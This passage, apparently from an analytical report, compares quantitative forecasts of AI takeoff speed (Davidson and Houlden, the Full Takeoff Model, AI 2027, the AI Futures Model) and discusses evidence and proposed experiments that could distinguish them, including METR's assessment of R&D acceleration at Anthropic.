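The software ceiling can stop software progress as well as slow it. Davidson and Houlden count each year of AI progress below the ceiling as four doublings, so their range of 6 to 16 years becomes 24 to 64 doublings. In this calculation, *r* falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, so a ceiling 24 doublings away nearly triples the time needed for 20. If the ceiling is fewer than 20 doublings away, software progress alone can't complete the 20. GATE's default ceiling leaves room for only about three doublings after full automation.

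### When new chips matter

In Davidson and Houlden's growth law, doubling the number of chips doubles both the experiments and the AI researchers a company can run, which makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips doesn't double in five months, so chip growth shortens the run only from 5.5 to 4.9 months.

In a slow takeoff with an *r* of 0.4, the same growth cuts the takeoff from 44 years to about six. Companies would have to keep expanding at that rate for all six years, but even a few years of growth would eliminate most of the longest takeoffs. Automating chip design would shorten them further. Lifland and colleagues say that including it in their model would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

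A low *r* therefore makes takeoff last several decades only if the supply of chips also stops growing, as it does in AI 2027's calculation.

### Why λ looks unimportant in one model and important in another

Davidson and Houlden label λ "less important" than their other three inputs. The closest equivalent in the Full Takeoff Model is the penalty for doing research in parallel, which Davidson ranks third in importance for takeoff speed, ahead of the returns to software research.

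The rankings differ mainly because the models set the initial speedup differently. Davidson and Houlden choose it separately from λ, so λ affects only what happens afterwards. In the Full Takeoff Model, the parallel penalty also determines how much faster research goes when AI adds labour.

The simple calculation can reproduce this difference. If full automation multiplies research labour by 900, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and λ alone determines the resulting speedup, then a λ of 0.15 gives a speedup of 2.8 and a run of 18 months. A λ of 0.3 gives a speedup of 7.7 and a run of about six months, and a λ of 0.6 gives a speedup of 59 and a run of 17 days. When the speedup stayed at 8, the run varied only from 6.4 to 4.2 months over the same range of λ.

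One of the most important assumptions is how much a sudden abundance of labour helps research, though it has a different name in each model. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for the size of the parallel penalty.

### What the published tests found

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Allow time to train each new model | Chance of three years' progress in one year rises from 56% to 57% |
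| Davidson and Houlden | Speed up research gradually before full automation, with a higher *r* and a more distant ceiling | Chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17% to 32% |
| Full Takeoff Model | Let AI help with research and production | Best-guess takeoff falls from 12 to 5 years |
| Full Takeoff Model | Lower the median training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP | Median takeoff falls from 2.9 to 1.7 years |
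| AI 2027 to AI Futures Model | Estimate the feedback from how quickly research taste improves | Each doubling of uplift takes 1.2 times as long as the last, instead of 0.7 times |

In all of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, labour can keep making up for scarce compute. They call this assumption important but do not vary it, so their probabilities leave out the possibility of a cap, which is one of the main reasons to expect a slow takeoff.

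The Full Takeoff Model's two most important inputs, the training requirement and the effective FLOP gap, mainly affect the time before AI has automated all research, so they have no direct equivalent in the simple calculation. They help explain why Davidson's median is three years, but not why forecasters disagree about what happens after full automation.

Davidson produced the ranking by moving one input at a time between a conservative and an aggressive value. Epoch AI, which ran the simulations, calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis". This method misses the effect of inputs that change together. In the main simulations, for example, fast growth in spending on software research usually comes with fast growth in spending on hardware research. Davidson thinks he made such links too strong, which would make very fast and very slow takeoffs too common in the simulations.

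The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change from AI 2027 to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. With Lifland's December inputs and a fixed number of experiments, 20 doublings of software from better taste alone would take 32 times as long as the first doubling. If taste improved quickly enough to match AI 2027's feedback, they would take about 5 times as long as the first. Lowering this one estimate moves the equivalent of *r* from about 2 to about 0.8, which can make the 20 doublings take more than six times as long.

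The project also found that in its simulations, limits to intelligence usually have little effect on the time to superintelligence. That fits the simple calculation, in which a distant ceiling adds only about a month.

The project broke down the five-year delay in its forecast for the arrival of the superhuman coder. A smaller effect from early automation accounted for about two years, and changes to other inputs, slower growth in compute and staff, and the addition of experiment compute accounted for about one year each. The project published no such breakdown for takeoff.

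### Disagreements about definitions

Some of the difference between forecasts disappears once they use the same milestones. Davidson and Houlden explain that even "full automation of AI research" could mean anything from a tenfold to a 100,000-fold increase in research labour. If the threshold is low, takeoff starts early and gradually, but if it is high, much of the software intelligence explosion happens before the measured takeoff begins.

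Subtracting median dates can also give a misleading takeoff length. Lifland told AXRP that his median dates were 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2035 for AI that matches top experts, about three years apart. But his median time from one to the other was about 1.25 years. The Automated Coder's arrival date and the time that follows both have long right tails, which push the second median date back by more than the median time between the two.

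AI 2027 gives a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) a progress multiplier of 25, while Davidson and Houlden's median speedup is 8. Part of the gap arises because AI 2027 measures the speedup against unaided humans at the same stage of research, while Davidson and Houlden measure it against the recent pace of progress.

### Disagreements about speed

Lowering *r* from 4 to 2 has little effect. With an eightfold initial speedup and a λ of 0.3, it lengthens the run from 2.5 to 3.3 months. Retraining time and growth in chips also make little difference to the typical fast run, although a fixed delay of several months would rule out the fastest ones.

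The initial speedup explains more of AI 2027's difference from Davidson and Houlden than *r* does. Raising *r* from 1.2 to 2.8, AI 2027's value for the stage after a SAR, shortens the run from 5.5 to 2.8 months. Also raising the initial speedup from 8 to 25 shortens it to less than one month. This comparison overstates the speedup's effect because the baselines differ, and the result is not AI 2027's own forecast.

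Whether a model predicts a takeoff of months or many years depends mostly on whether *r* is far below 1, whether scarce experiments limit research to a few times today's speed, and whether software runs out of room to improve. A high *r* makes almost no difference if research speed is tightly capped, and a nearby ceiling on software improvement soon pushes even a high *r* below 1. If any of these assumptions makes software progress slow, growth in chips, otherwise a minor input, becomes the main influence on how long takeoff lasts.

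## What observations would tell the models apart

The assumptions that most affect takeoff speed are about what happens once AI does nearly all AI research, which nobody has observed yet. Evidence from before that point can tell the models apart only where they make different predictions about the period before it.

| Observation | A fast takeoff driven by software | A slower or more economy-wide takeoff | How well it separates them |
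|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI capabilities | Keeps speeding up as AI does more research | Stays steady, or speeds up once and settles | Weakly so far |
| Software progress compared with AI's contribution to research | Both keep rising | Software progress levels off as experiments run short | Well, once AI contributes much more than now |
| World output | Little change until late in takeoff | Growth far above 3% a year before research accelerates greatly | Weakly so far |
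| Order of automation | AI research before most other work | Many other jobs before AI research | Fairly well for the route, less well for the speed |
| Gaps between milestones | Months | Years | Very well, but only during takeoff |

### Has AI progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures of AI ability: an index that combines many benchmarks, METR's time horizon, a measure of mathematical ability, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, and checked how well each curve predicted later results.

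Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best fit for the other three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as steeply. On WeirdML, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on training for those conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

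These results fit both a fast and a slow takeoff. A new training method can produce a jump and a steeper line even if AI does none of the research. If AI does speed up AI research, the line should keep curving upwards, and several curves of that kind also fit the individual measures well. The timing suggests that training methods were the main cause, since Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 on its index and October 2024 on METR's time horizon. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that a measurement error common to both measures could explain the change. The three measures on which progress sped up also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

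The later acceleration at Anthropic is more relevant to takeoff, because AI probably caused most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with internal data and about 15 staff interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

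That estimate depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

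A twofold speedup is compatible with a slow takeoff and counts mainly against forecasts that AI would contribute little at this stage. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### Does software progress keep up with AI's contribution?

A more direct test is to compare the speedup in software progress with the amount of research labour AI adds. If a shortage of experiments limits research, the pace of software progress will level off even as AI adds more labour.

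Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much labour must increase to double the overall rate of progress. Software is only one source of progress, so it has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, labour has to increase by roughly the square of that speedup. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's role, Cotra puts the increase at 4 to 9 times. Several months of faster progress have used up the easier discoveries, so the increase needed today may be about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a labour increase of about 12 times.

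The two numbers agree well, but we can't tell from them whether there is a ceiling ahead. The table uses the production function from Forethought's analysis of compute limits, with equal weights on labour and compute. It shows how fast software would improve, relative to today's pace, if labour grew but experiment compute did not. A lower ρ means labour is a poorer substitute for compute.

| ρ | 12 times the labour | 100 times |
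|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 10 |
| −0.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| −0.4 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If software normally provides half of all progress, this implies that software is improving about 2.4 times as fast. METR would not be surprised if the overall pace were between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier pace. With the same share due to AI, the range for software is about 1.5 to 3.8, which includes every value in the first column. At 100 times the labour, the predictions run from 2 to 10, so even a measurement this rough could rule out some of them. Repeating METR's assessment in a year could therefore be much more informative than the first assessment was.

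METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is mild evidence against the lowest ceilings on acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A ceiling of five or six times the usual pace would be hard to notice when progress is at 2.4 times that pace.

The labour side of the comparison is just as uncertain. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. In May, METR (2026) gave little weight to a survey of Anthropic's staff because of its sample size and framing, and because people have difficulty judging their own speedup. If staff overestimate AI's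 help, software has responded more strongly to additional labour than the table assumes, which would favour a faster takeoff.

### Growth in world output

World output will almost certainly grow far less in 2027 than the 23% in GATE's default scenario. Such a shortfall would be only weak evidence against the model's account of automation, because actual spending on AI is a small fraction of what GATE's planner invests.

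A fairer test is whether growth rises with automation as the model predicts. In Potlogea and Ho's results, growth passes 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of tasks, whenever that happens. Testing this would require measuring what share of tasks AI can do across the whole economy, including physical work. AI is also still a small part of the world economy. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue is about $100 billion, less than 0.1% of world output.

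Ordinary economic growth isn't evidence against AI 2027, because most of the takeoff it describes happens inside one company within a year. If world output grew by 10% a year while AI still added little to AI research, Erdil and Barnett would look right about the order of events. If AI research became ten times as fast while world output still grew by 3% a year, Kokotajlo and Lifland would look right instead. Neither had happened by December 2026.

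### Which work does AI take over first?

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over many other jobs before it can fully automate research, while Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI companies to automate their own research early. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI masters small groups of tasks abruptly or improves across many at once. They had workers evaluate AI on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the workers' own jobs, and found little evidence of abrupt surges in over 17,000 evaluations.

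Broad improvement fits Erdil and Barnett's view that research and other office work need many of the same abilities. But the study leaves out physical work, and it measures what AI can do, not what employers use it for.

Researchers need a detailed list of AI research tasks to track the order in which AI automates them. The US government's job database, O\*NET, describes the work of computer scientists in 15 broad tasks, such as analysing problems to develop solutions. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of more than sixty, including monitoring training runs and keeping large clusters of chips working. Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how much AI contributes. A 0 means AI adds nothing, a 3 means it does large parts of the task under close human direction, and a 5 means it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

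If researchers rated other occupations in the same way, they could see which work AI takes over first. But the ratings are subjective, and nobody knows which tasks AI has to take over before progress accelerates by itself. For example, AI researchers might not need to write memos for one another. People may also keep finding new work that AI can't do, so the automated share of an old list of tasks could approach 100% while humans remained essential.

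*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 further metrics, mostly for companies to collect. They include how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital.

The order in which AI automates different kinds of work is better evidence about the route to advanced AI than about the speed of takeoff. AI could take over most office work before it could do AI research, and still improve very quickly once it could do both.

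### The gaps between milestones

The difference between AI 2027's forecast and the AI Futures Model should be obvious once AI passes the first milestones. In AI 2027's forecast, the median gaps between successive milestones are about four, four and two months. With Lifland's December 2025 inputs, the AI Futures Model puts superintelligence about five years after the Automated Coder.

The arrival dates may be disputed, though. Lifland and colleagues say a superhuman AI researcher arrives roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI, and companies are unlikely to test that preference by giving up either one.

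Forecasters could instead time each doubling of AI's effect on research speed. If the first doubling after full automation takes three months, the second ends 5.1 months after automation with feedback as strong as AI 2027's, and 6.6 months after with Lifland's December inputs. That six-week difference would be hard to detect because METR's range of plausible speedups spans more than a doubling. By the end of its second doubling, the fast takeoff would be more than halfway through the nine months it needs for six doublings.

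Doublings before full automation are a poor substitute for doublings after it. While AI is still taking over research tasks, its effect can double faster and faster even if progress would slow down after full automation.

### Grading AI 2027's predictions

AI 2027 made specific predictions for 2025 and 2026, and its developers have compared them with what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace by February 2026, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

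Public attention to AI had grown less than the scenario predicted, which was its largest error. China had also not brought its AI companies together in a national project. Frontier AI revenue, by contrast, has grown quickly. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026.

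In February, AI's effect on research speed was far behind the AI 2027 scenario, largely because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025. By November, it was five months ahead of the scenario, according to METR's figures. Such a large change in nine months shows how hard this effect is to measure.

Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation stretches takeoff by the same proportion as the years before it, although progress in the two periods depends on different things. Through 2026, the scenario's progress comes mainly from human researchers, more computing power and partial help from AI. A scenario with a ten-year takeoff could have included the same predictions for those years. Diminishing returns after full automation, the limits on experiments and the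 software ceiling could not yet have affected the results.

Staff surveys and revenue also provide little evidence about what happens after the Automated Coder arrives. Anthropic's surveys suggest that the coding speedup from AI rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The AI Futures Project uses such figures to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive.

Early automation of coding is still some evidence for a fast takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulations, the arrival of a superhuman coder in 2027 multiplies the odds of feedback stronger than AI 2027's by about 2.6, though the forecasters built part of that link into the inputs.

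### Experiments that could help

In November 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill proposed experiments that would change one factor at a time. Such experiments could show how AI research works sooner than waiting for AI companies to automate it.

One proposed test is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a leading company with a tenth of its compute would keep 40% of its research speed. A result at or above that level would support AI 2027's multipliers, and a much lower one would support Erdil and Barnett. The budgets would have to differ by far more than tenfold to show how low a ceiling compute puts on research speed. With a tenth of the compute, the production function predicts 32% of the usual speed if ρ is 0 and 18% if it is −1. With a thousandth, it predicts 3.2% and 0.2%, a sixteenfold difference.

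Ho and Whitfill propose testing whether algorithms developed in small training runs also work well in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make a great deal of progress with few chips, but if they often fail, a software intelligence explosion would need many experiments near the size of the largest models. They also want to measure how much past software progress came from better data. A large share would make them less confident in an explosion. They warn that only a few organisations can afford tests at the largest scale.

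Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time. The problem could be to train NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently. Because the time is fixed, researchers could separate the limits on working together from the growing difficulty of long-term progress. They could also see how many agents a team can have before they start to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

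Under Davidson and Houlden's growth law, each tenfold increase in agents should make progress about twice as fast. If results instead stopped improving beyond a certain team size, Trammell's concern would look justified, and forecasts that depend on millions of AI researchers would need to be lowered. If better tools raised that limit as fast as the teams grew, the usual models would remain plausible. Researchers should run the test both with a fixed total of experiment compute and with a fixed amount per agent, because otherwise a shortage of chips could look like poor coordination.

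METR published a study of AI research progress on NanoGPT in April 2026. NanoGPT is convenient because experiments on it are cheap and easy to score, but research on the largest models differs in both respects. In July 2026, Trammell wrote that researchers had barely studied how far technology can raise the limit on parallel work.

### Could the evidence arrive in time?

There is a good case that observations won't tell the models apart. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. AI company researchers, forecasters and policy experts tried to find evidence that would settle how far AI could automate its own development. They found that people on both sides could explain away results that seemed to contradict their views.

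At the time, for example, leading models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame poor software tools. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, the person who expects slow progress can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to define and check. If nobody has seen a bottleneck, it may not exist, or it may not have started to matter yet.

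Kokotajlo and Lifland also conceded in December 2025 that there was too little evidence to extrapolate takeoff from. The disagreement is still testable, however. A software speedup of ten times or more on nearly fixed experiment compute would be very hard to reconcile with a low ceiling. It would be equally hard to reconcile AI 2027 with a speedup that stayed near two times while AI supplied a hundred times the labour.

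Better measurements could make such a result visible sooner. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies report how much work they delegate to AI, how often people have to intervene and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. They also arrange research tasks into levels of difficulty, from engineering and running experiments to coming up with ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two, so there may be little data on them until shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from each level to the next.
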